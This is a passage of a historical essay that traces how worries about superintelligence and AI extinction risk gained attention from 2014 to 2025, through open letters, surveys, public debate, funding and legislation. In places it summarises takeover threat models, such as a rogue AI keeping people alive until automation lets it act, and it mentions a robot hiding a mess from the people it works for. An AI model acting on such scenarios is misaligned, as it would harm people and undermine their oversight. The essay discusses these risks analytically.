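Musk was worried about AI before Bostrom's book came out. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on AI because it might have a dangerous outcome. In August he recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Oxford Martin School, which included Bostrom's institute, helped to spread the remark in *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. On October 24, answering a question from the audience at MIT, Musk said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", suggested national or international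 regulation, and compared AI's developers to a man in a story who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he became so absorbed in the subject that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself. It also reports that he had invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain.

Reporters said openly why they were interested. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, remarked on the unusual force of the warning, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* explained that when such a technological pioneer worries, "the world listens". Bill Joy had received attention in 2000 for much the same reason. Neither Hawking nor Musk had done research in AI, so their worry added little to the evidence, but it allowed professors and officials to raise the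 subject without having to mention the Singularity Institute.

### Puerto Rico

Tegmark helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and its first large project was to bring people worried about AI together with the people building it. In early January 2015 it held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, without journalists. Bostrom, Russell, Musk and Vinge attended, as did academic AI researchers and people from companies such as DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier.

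The open letter from the meeting was deliberately mild. It said that AI research was making steady progress, that the possible benefits were huge, and that more researchers should work on making AI robust and beneficial as well as capable. "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do," it said. The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence. An attached research agenda discussed subjects such as legal liability for self-driving cars before turning to the intelligence explosion, where it quoted the AAAI panel's scepticism.

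Thousands of people signed, including the chairs of that panel, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, and leading neural network researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Signing did not require agreeing with Bostrom, so the signatures are weak evidence of what AI researchers expected. They do show that researchers no longer thought appearing on a list with him would damage their reputations.

Musk gave the institute $10 million the same month. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants, and 37 received about $7 million in total in July, part of it from the funder Open Philanthropy. Most of the winners were university researchers working on problems such as how to explain or verify a program's decisions. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a new centre for AI policy that Bostrom directed.

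In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed AI safety without relying on the idea of a singularity. It uses the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. Ordinary machine-learning researchers could run experiments on these problems. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The resulting principles called for strict controls on AI systems designed to improve themselves recursively.

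### Why AI researchers changed their minds

Selman explained the change in slides that the Future of Life Institute put online. According to Selman in *Intelligence Explosion*, when the AAAI panel met, warnings about AI came from outside the field and struck its members as alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

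Selman's main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had written programs for planning, reasoning and making decisions on the assumption that the program would be given a description of its surroundings, but no system could reliably provide one. Selman said that even Stanley, the Stanford car that won a driverless race across the desert in 2005, drove around "blind". Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to all the older techniques. His example was robots that watched people on video, predicted what they would do next, and planned sequences of hundreds of actions to help them.

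Perception had improved because neural networks finally had enough data and computing power. Selman took this as support for Hans Moravec, who had long argued that hardware was the main obstacle. Selman added that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing in AI on an unprecedented scale.

Selman's testimony is stronger evidence than Hawking's because Selman knew the field, had co-chaired the panel that reassured the public, and gave technical reasons for changing his mind. But better perception is evidence about when machines might match people (the first premise of Chalmers's argument), not about whether they could then redesign themselves ever faster (the third premise, which is Good's). Selman also listed common sense as an unsolved problem. A program could not tell what was made of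 Styrofoam in the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." AI systems now answer such questions easily.

There was still no agreement about what to do. Face recognition already existed, and nobody could contain it the way the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 could contain dangerous experiments, behind physical barriers. Selman thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but he had more hope for safeguards built into AI systems, such as limits that a designer could prove the system would stay within or a separate program to monitor it.

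### Overpopulation on Mars

Many of his colleagues still thought the discussion premature. The most quoted objection came in March 2015 from Andrew Ng, who had also been on the AAAI panel and was now chief scientist at Baidu. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, though he did not deny that either might become a problem one day.

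Russell answered in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His version fits the facts better, because several companies were already trying to build human-level AI in 2015, while nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. Ng's remark is strongest as a doubt about whether early safety work is useful, since it is hard to make a machine safe when you don't know how it will work. Some of MIRI's early mathematics has had little to do with the systems that companies went on to build.

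In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to alarmists who predicted an AI apocalypse, singling out Musk and Hawking. Visitors to its website had chosen them from a list of nominees. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that such talk would frighten the public and slow down useful research. But investment in AI grew enormously over the next few years. Musk was an odd choice, since he had helped to found the AI laboratory OpenAI a month earlier.

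Oren Etzioni ran the AI institute founded by Paul Allen, who had written about the "complexity brake". Etzioni objected that Bostrom relied on surveys of people who were not real experts, and in March 2016 he ran his own survey. The AAAI, which reserves fellowships for leading researchers, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 193 of its fellows, and 80 replied. Its single question was when we would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition.

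| Answer | Share of replies | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that for 92.5% of the fellows, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline said the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. One fellow told him Bostrom was a "professional scare monger".

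Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine that the fellows had not been asked about threats. A person can expect superintelligence in forty years and still think it extremely dangerous. Russell had filled in the questionnaire and ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the most prominent people warning about superintelligence as evidence against the warnings. Bostrom too had written that he thought the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates.

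Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey measured. The real evidence for Etzioni is the second largest group, the quarter of respondents who answered "never", though the 113 fellows who did not reply might have answered differently. Larger surveys later collected AI researchers' views on both timing and risks.

### Arguments from a programmer and an AI researcher

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who ran a bookmarking website, made the most entertaining attack in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016. He set out Bostrom's premises fairly, then offered about a dozen reasons to doubt them. Several used humorous examples to argue that intelligence alone does not give anyone power over less intelligent creatures. Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, and Australians with machine guns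 lost a war against emus in the 1930s. The emu example is weaker than it sounds, because Australian farmers later did much better with fences and bounties.

Cegłowski also argued from the outside, without addressing the premises. If people in robes offer you a persuasive argument for joining their commune, he said, you are right to pay attention to the robes. He saw people who expected to live forever or save the universe, enjoyed the feeling, and asked for donations, and he thought this was reason enough to be wary. He worried that such beliefs made programmers grandiose and distracted them from the surveillance systems they were building.

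This is the argument multifoliaterose had predicted that clever people would make. It's a reasonable way to choose what to read but a less reliable way to judge what is true, since it led to a different conclusion once professors in suits said the same things. Cegłowski opened his own talk with the physicists who checked, before testing the first atomic bomb, that it would not set fire to the atmosphere. They were also a small group with an alarming idea, and people now agree that they were right to check.

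In November 2017, François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, challenged Good's hypothesis in an essay called *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that all intelligence is specialised, and that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive its first few days in the sea. He also argued that most of what a person can do comes from outside the brain, from language, books and tools, so improving the brain alone would not help much. Science, he added, already improves itself, because its discoveries produce better instruments and methods. But he thought its progress had been only roughly linear, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially, because each improvement runs into a new bottleneck.

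Yudkowsky replied on MIRI's blog the following week. He wrote that humans evolved to live on the savannah but have walked on the moon, while chimpanzees haven't, so some minds are far more general than others. This adequately answers the octopus example and part of the second argument, since a chimpanzee raised in a library would learn little from it. That October, Yudkowsky had stressed the importance of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of the board game Go. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a world champion, without using what people had learned about Go over centuries. Hanson replied that Go was a single, narrow game, and that machines had beaten people at narrow tasks for decades.

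Chollet's point about science is the strongest of the three and a version of the doubt Hanson raised in 1996. But today's scientists have much the same brains as their predecessors, whereas machines that did research could become both more numerous and better at it. In 2017, neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky had measurements that could show whether this would be enough.

### Evidence, credentials or money?

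AI researchers received Good's argument very differently in 2015 than in 2009 because neural networks worked by then, which is also the reason Selman gave. The argument itself had not changed. Credentials alone cannot explain the difference either. Joy had been famous in 2000, Chalmers was a leading philosopher in 2010, and Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the late 1990s, much of that time from Oxford, but none of them had persuaded many AI researchers.

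Credentials counted for more outside the field. Few journalists could judge a result in image recognition, but they all knew who Hawking was. Bostrom and Yudkowsky made nearly the same argument in the same years, and newspapers mostly listened to Bostrom, the professor. His credentials don't fully explain this, because some of the respect was for his book, which was more careful and complete than anything Yudkowsky had published on the subject. Even Russell's standing had limits, because some machine learning researchers saw him as a representative of an older kind of AI that their own methods had replaced.

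Donors mostly gave money after they had been persuaded. Tallinn and Musk paid for research because they were already worried. The clearest case is Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose standards multifoliaterose had applied to the Singularity Institute. In 2012 Karnofsky explained at length why he would not recommend donating to the institute, partly because it lacked impressive endorsements. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the danger from AI, and Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run, had made that danger a priority. The Singularity Institute had hoped to raise up to $230,000 in its last fundraising drive before it became MIRI. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy alone had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

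Once the money arrived, though, it helped produce more credentials. A doctoral student could now get a grant to work on AI safety, publish at a respected conference and become a professor whom journalists would call. Someone who later counted the academics working on the problem might take their number as independent evidence that the problem was real, although it partly reflected the opinions of a few donors.

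Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) credits Bostrom's book more than any other with moving worries about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". But it also says legislators took up these worries mainly because OpenAI had released systems of the kinds Bostrom described. Governments had shown little interest before that. A White House report of October 2016 concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The British government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 said the government took the long-term risk from "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, but the rest of the document was mostly about skills, investment and growth.

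## Chatbots, open letters and the charge of distraction, 2022–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on November 30, 2022. It ran on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people were using it within about two months. Many of them had met the idea of dangerous or godlike machines only in films and magazines. Now they could ask a machine for a legal letter or a sea shanty and get one in seconds, though it sometimes contained invented facts. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on March 14, 2023. Neither model could redesign itself, so neither was direct evidence for Good's hypothesis. But it was no longer possible to claim, as Brown and Duguid had in their 2000 reply to Joy, that computers were about as far as ever from the language of a five-year-old.

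### A letter and an article

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was much blunter than the mild open letter the institute had organised in 2015. Dated March 22 but in the news from March 29, it called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Without using the word "singularity", it asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda, take over even the fulfilling jobs, and eventually outnumber and replace us. Its practical proposals included outside audits, liability for harm, and watermarks on synthetic text and images.

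The letter had 1,125 signatures when Business Insider covered it, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000. Some early signatures were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions two, those of the Meta scientist Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping.

Much of the press treated the letter as Musk's. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and PC Gamer put its 2021 gift at about $4.2 million. Those experts included Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the harms of language models with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. The letter cited that paper as evidence of profound risk, in the same footnote as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Mitchell told Reuters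 it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". In a joint statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

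Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. His central claim, in a *Time* article published on March 29, was that if anyone built a superhumanly clever AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that broke the ban. Critics accused him of encouraging violence. He replied that he meant states enforcing a treaty, not individuals attacking laboratories.

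### Laughter at the White House briefing

At the White House press briefing the next day, March 30, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signers of the pause letter wanted. He then read out Yudkowsky's line about everyone on Earth and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The official transcript records laughter. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed too and complimented him on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She said five times during the exchange that there was a "comprehensive process", and ended by thanking him for the drama.

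News outlets differed in how seriously they treated the story. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* presented it as comedy, with a headline about a robot apocalypse. The *Independent* put the press secretary's laugh in its headline, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023). Fox News, Doocy's employer, was more serious. In *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, it complained that the administration was staying on the sidelines and added that the National Security Council had not commented after more than 24 hours.

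The laughter is weak evidence that the idea seemed absurd to officials in early 2023, though people have since used it to show that. Doocy's question was an obvious comic understatement, and some of the room was laughing at the joke. Jean-Pierre's answer is more revealing, because the only document she could point to was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022, whose five principles concern matters such as discrimination, privacy and the right to deal with a human. The White House had a policy on the harms that Gebru and Mitchell wrote about but none on the one that Yudkowsky wrote about.

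### Hinton leaves Google

On May 1 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the reporter, Cade Metz, that part of him regretted his life's work. He had not signed the pause letter or a second letter, in which 19 current and former leaders of the AAAI warned of AI's risks. He did not want to criticise Google or other companies before he left the company. The second letter's signers included Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel that set out to reassure the public in 2009.

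Hinton gave Metz three reasons for changing his mind. He had thought language models were inferior to the way people handle language, but as companies trained them on far more data, he began to suspect that their inner workings might be better than the brain's. He also compared AI with what it had been five years earlier and told people to "take the difference and propagate it forwards". His third reason was that the systems picked up unexpected behaviour from their data while companies were starting to let them run the code they wrote. He had once expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more.

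Hinton's second reason is a short version of Kurzweil's argument from extended curves, and it has the same weakness. His first deserved more attention, because few people knew more about how neural networks learn. That knowledge also made him a better witness than Joy or Hawking, though he had less authority on other questions, such as whether governments could agree to control AI. His most immediate worries were ordinary ones, that false photos and text would flood the internet and that machines would take people's jobs.

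Metz told the story as a pioneer's change of heart, with a comparison to Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb. Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) used the same story to introduce a dispute over whether the main dangers are in the future or the present. It quoted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who wanted people to ask "whose needs are being put front and center" when they talk about risk. Reporters came to usually present the subject as a dispute between these two views.

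### Twenty-two words

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) among the signatories, along with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author. No leaders from Meta signed.

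Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers and told *New York Times* readers that they were in the unusual position of warning about a technology they were racing one another to build. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for people who had voiced their fears only in private. He had kept it short because a list of 30 proposals would have divided the signers. For ABC News, Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, called it "a sobering alarm". The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) was more suspicious and raised the questions of who funded the centre and what the companies stood to gain.

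The 2015 letter had left out extinction so that almost any AI researcher could sign it. The 2023 statement was only about extinction, so a signature meant much more. But the statement gave no probability, date or mechanism. The centre's own list of dangers included AI-designed chemical weapons as well as minds beyond human control, and someone could have signed with only the weapons in mind. The signatures show that hundreds of informed people thought the risk of extinction deserved serious attention, but not how many of them expected an intelligence explosion.

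By summer, an extreme view had become "a mainstream talking point", according to a magazine article reposted by OODA Loop. In the same article, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, explained this by saying that "ghost stories are contagious".

### The charge of distraction

The most common objection that summer was that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, made this objection and argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial added that this portrayal lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and engineers dominate the discussion, when the people AI harms should be part of it.

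The harms were not in doubt. Police had arrested people because of false matches by face-recognition software. The Markup, an American news site, had investigated systems in Los Angeles and Wisconsin that it considered unfair. In *Apocalypse Not*, its managing editor, Reilly (2024), complained that powerful people in technology ignored such unglamorous subjects and asked everyone else "to train our attention on fantasy". Gebru and Torres made a similar complaint about where attention went in their paper on TESCREAL.

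Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers gave the argument its fullest form in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that a rogue superintelligence that killed everyone would need power stations, mines, chip factories and shipping that run without people. Until those exist, it would have good reason to keep us alive, and each step towards full automation would give people a chance to notice and intervene. They concluded that extinction was very unlikely, though not impossible. They also argued that, because governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems, making extinction a global priority would take effort away from dealing with surveillance, disinformation and the effect of AI on workers.

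They also gave an example of the two goals conflicting directly. A ban on publishing the inner workings of powerful models might make a rogue system less likely, but it would also make the models harder for outsiders to inspect and help a few companies keep a monopoly. This is the strongest part of the essay, because the conflict would remain even if legislators had unlimited time. Their comparison with asteroids is less convincing. They wrote that the world spends relatively little on preventing an impact because one is so improbable, but astronomers have estimated that probability and tracked most of the largest objects, and nobody has done anything comparable for AI.

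Replies came quickly. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that the editors had dismissed the danger "without engagement". In *Time*, Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) argued that people could take the extreme danger seriously and still talk about present harms. The philosopher Huw Price, a founder of the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, wrote a longer answer, *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He proposed the title as a slogan for a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it.

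Price's example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price considered that rate a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from any technology that could end the human species. He concluded that the editors of *Nature* would have needed extraordinary confidence to dismiss the warnings.

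The rule needs a limit, however. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing seven astronauts carries the same expected loss as a chance of about one in 114 trillion of losing eight billion people. Nobody could show that any new technology is that safe, so applying the rule strictly would forbid everything. Richards and colleagues had raised this problem by comparing the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. Price replied that the probabilities experts were giving for AI were "very far from tiny". He was right about that, so the disagreement is over whether those estimates mean anything. His rule also shows only that people should take the risk seriously, not how to divide a budget between that risk and biased software, which was the critics' complaint.

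### Did attention to other harms fall?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether worry about existential risk crowds out worry about present harms, using three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

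Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

| Rating of present harms | Change in the first or second experiment | Change in the third experiment |
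|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the distraction argument were true of readers, these numbers should be negative, but the only negative one is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four will usually look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely.

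This is good evidence about readers, but five headlines are few compared with months of news. Participants can also rate every danger highly, while a minister has to choose which one to hold a summit about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

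The institutional evidence from 2023 is thinner and more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic misuse. The critics had a better case at the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park two days later. Three of the four discussions of risk there dealt with subjects close to extinction, and the fourth dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already working on present harms.

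Funding did not disappear either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. On November 1 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public. In a simple statistical model of Google searches since January 2022, more searches about existential risk were associated with somewhat fewer about copyright, somewhat more about the League, and no clear change for most related topics. These figures can't show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, but they do rule out the claim that the other subjects disappeared.

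*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the rush of investment and the prominence of technology executives, as critics claimed. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT led to the investment, which then led to the fear. In Britain, a House of Lords committee partly agreed with the critics. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee found fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, though it would not rule out a catastrophe.

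### Fear as advertising

Other critics thought the warnings were good for business. In the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), written the same week as the pause letter, technology columnist Brian Merchant argued that frightening people was a way to sell the product, because a program thought capable of ending the world would also seem capable of routine office work. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes him as saying that scaring off customers is no concern "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises".

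Critics also suspected that large AI companies wanted rules that would favour them. Altman had told a Senate committee on May 16 that AI could "go quite wrong", and he supported licences for the makers of the largest models. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz recalled that Facebook had also asked for regulation and then got a say when others wrote the laws. A licence favours large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 1% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $1 billion, but half the budget of one that spends $20 million. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused company laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

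The two parts of this charge are hard to reconcile. The editors of *Nature* thought that fear of extinction weakened the case for regulation, while Kantrowitz thought it invited regulation that the companies could shape. Both could be right about different rules, but then almost anything a company did would confirm the charge.

The history also counts against the idea that the companies made up the danger to sell chatbots. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been saying so for longer, and the only products they had to sell were books. Hinton left his employer before he spoke out. Meta also had language models and would have gained as much from making them seem dangerous, but it called the fears ridiculous. It had a commercial motive for its opinion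 too, because it planned to give its models away and strict rules would have made that difficult.

But an executive can sincerely believe a warning and still profit from it. A chief executive who thinks a technology may kill everyone and builds it anyway should explain why. The usual explanation was that somebody less careful would otherwise build it first, which is also what an ambitious company would want to believe. Merchant's argument was a good reason to give an executive's warning less weight than Hinton's, but not to conclude that the warning was false.

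### Who paid for the concern?

In July 2023 Nitasha Tiku reported in the *Washington Post* that the subject had reached the universities. Open Philanthropy, a funder started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had by her account spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to work against rogue AI. A new fellowship offered student organisers as much as $80,000 a year. It added $14,500 towards their health insurance, and their groups could claim expenses of up to $100,000. AI safety clubs had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half. At Stanford, Open Philanthropy had given more than $1.5 million to start an initiative on existential risk, led by the epidemiologist Steve Luby and the historian of technology Paul Edwards.

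"The conversation is just hijacked," Gebru told the *Post*. Although Edwards had taken the money, he had doubts too. He found the movement's online writing readable but thought it bypassed proper expert review, in "a kind of alternate universe" without the academic world. The *Post* also reported that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was married to one co-founder of Anthropic and was the brother-in-law of another.

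Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that harms such as algorithmic racism deserved a robust response but came from the same root problem, AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund work on the speculative risks because few others would, as it had done with pandemics before the coronavirus.

Levine's second point is persuasive, because a charity that wants its money to make a difference should look for neglected subjects. The first is only partly true. Some biased programs are mistakes, but one of the harms Gebru and her colleagues had in mind was companies training models on artists' work without paying them. Those systems behave as their makers intended, so research on making AI follow instructions would not help the artists.

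Funding explains much about who was ready to talk in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. But funding does not explain why so many people started listening that spring. The *Post*'s own examples suggest that the products were the reason. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's AI safety group, found the theory hard to believe when he first heard it, but the progress of 2022 made the warnings seem prescient to him. Even Edwards, who said flatly that AI would not take over the world's computers in the next 20 or 30 years, told Tiku that ChatGPT had convinced him there should be room to think about safety.

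### The cooler mood of 2024

No laboratory paused during the six months that the letter had asked for, which ended in September 2023, and the companies kept releasing models. In November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had not accused him of neglecting safety, but two of the directors who voted against him had links to effective altruism, and many commentators took the affair as a defeat for people who wanted to slow AI development.

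Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, judged in May that the community's early efforts had failed. He wrote that the pause letter had drawn headlines and retweets but had not slowed AI's momentum, and that regulation had not changed the laboratories' long-term plans. A group of senators had just published a roadmap for AI policy that dealt mainly with innovation but included a section on risks. Frazier thought the next few months would show whether the people worried about AI were a movement or only a collection of individuals with vague concerns.

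In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned within hours of each other. They had led the team responsible for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team. It then emerged that departing employees could lose their shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public.

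The protest led OpenAI to release former staff from those promises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* argues that a company that wanted to use extinction as a distraction would have no reason to silence people who talked about it, yet these agreements covered criticism of every kind. The resignations otherwise changed little, and OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that October at a valuation of $157 billion.

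The larger test was a California bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that hardly any model had reached. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued them if they neglected these duties and the model helped cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Wiener avoided the language of superintelligence, and the bill covered dangers such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids.

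Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. So did Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The opponents said it would drive companies out of the state and deter developers from publishing their models openly, the conflict that Richards and colleagues had described.

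SB 1047 also tested the theory that companies warned of catastrophe to get regulation, and the result counted against it. Altman had asked the Senate to require licences, a stricter measure than anything in the bill, yet his company opposed the bill and said that such rules should come from the federal government. OpenAI may have wanted only rules that it could help write or that would never arrive, but in that case fear was not bringing the company the regulation it wanted.

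The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Without dismissing the danger, he wrote that the bill singled out models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In the 30 days before the veto he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including some on deepfakes, watermarks and sexual images of children.

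## Laboratory leaders and politicians take up the idea, 2025–2026

Bostrom and most of the people who followed him dropped the word "singularity" because it embarrassed them. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used it in the title of an essay. Within eighteen months, a young researcher's warning about "self-improving superintelligence" had drawn more than 100 million views, and a British prime minister had described recursive self-improvement to a committee of MPs. President Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, had also set up a "Super Intelligence Force".

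### A gentle singularity

"We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*. He argued that the least likely part of the work was done, and that existing systems would help people build better ones. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and he thought researchers might one day do a decade's work in a year, or even a month. He called this process a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because he did not claim that any AI was rewriting its own code unaided. He expected other self-reinforcing loops, such as robots that run the mines and factories needed to make more robots.

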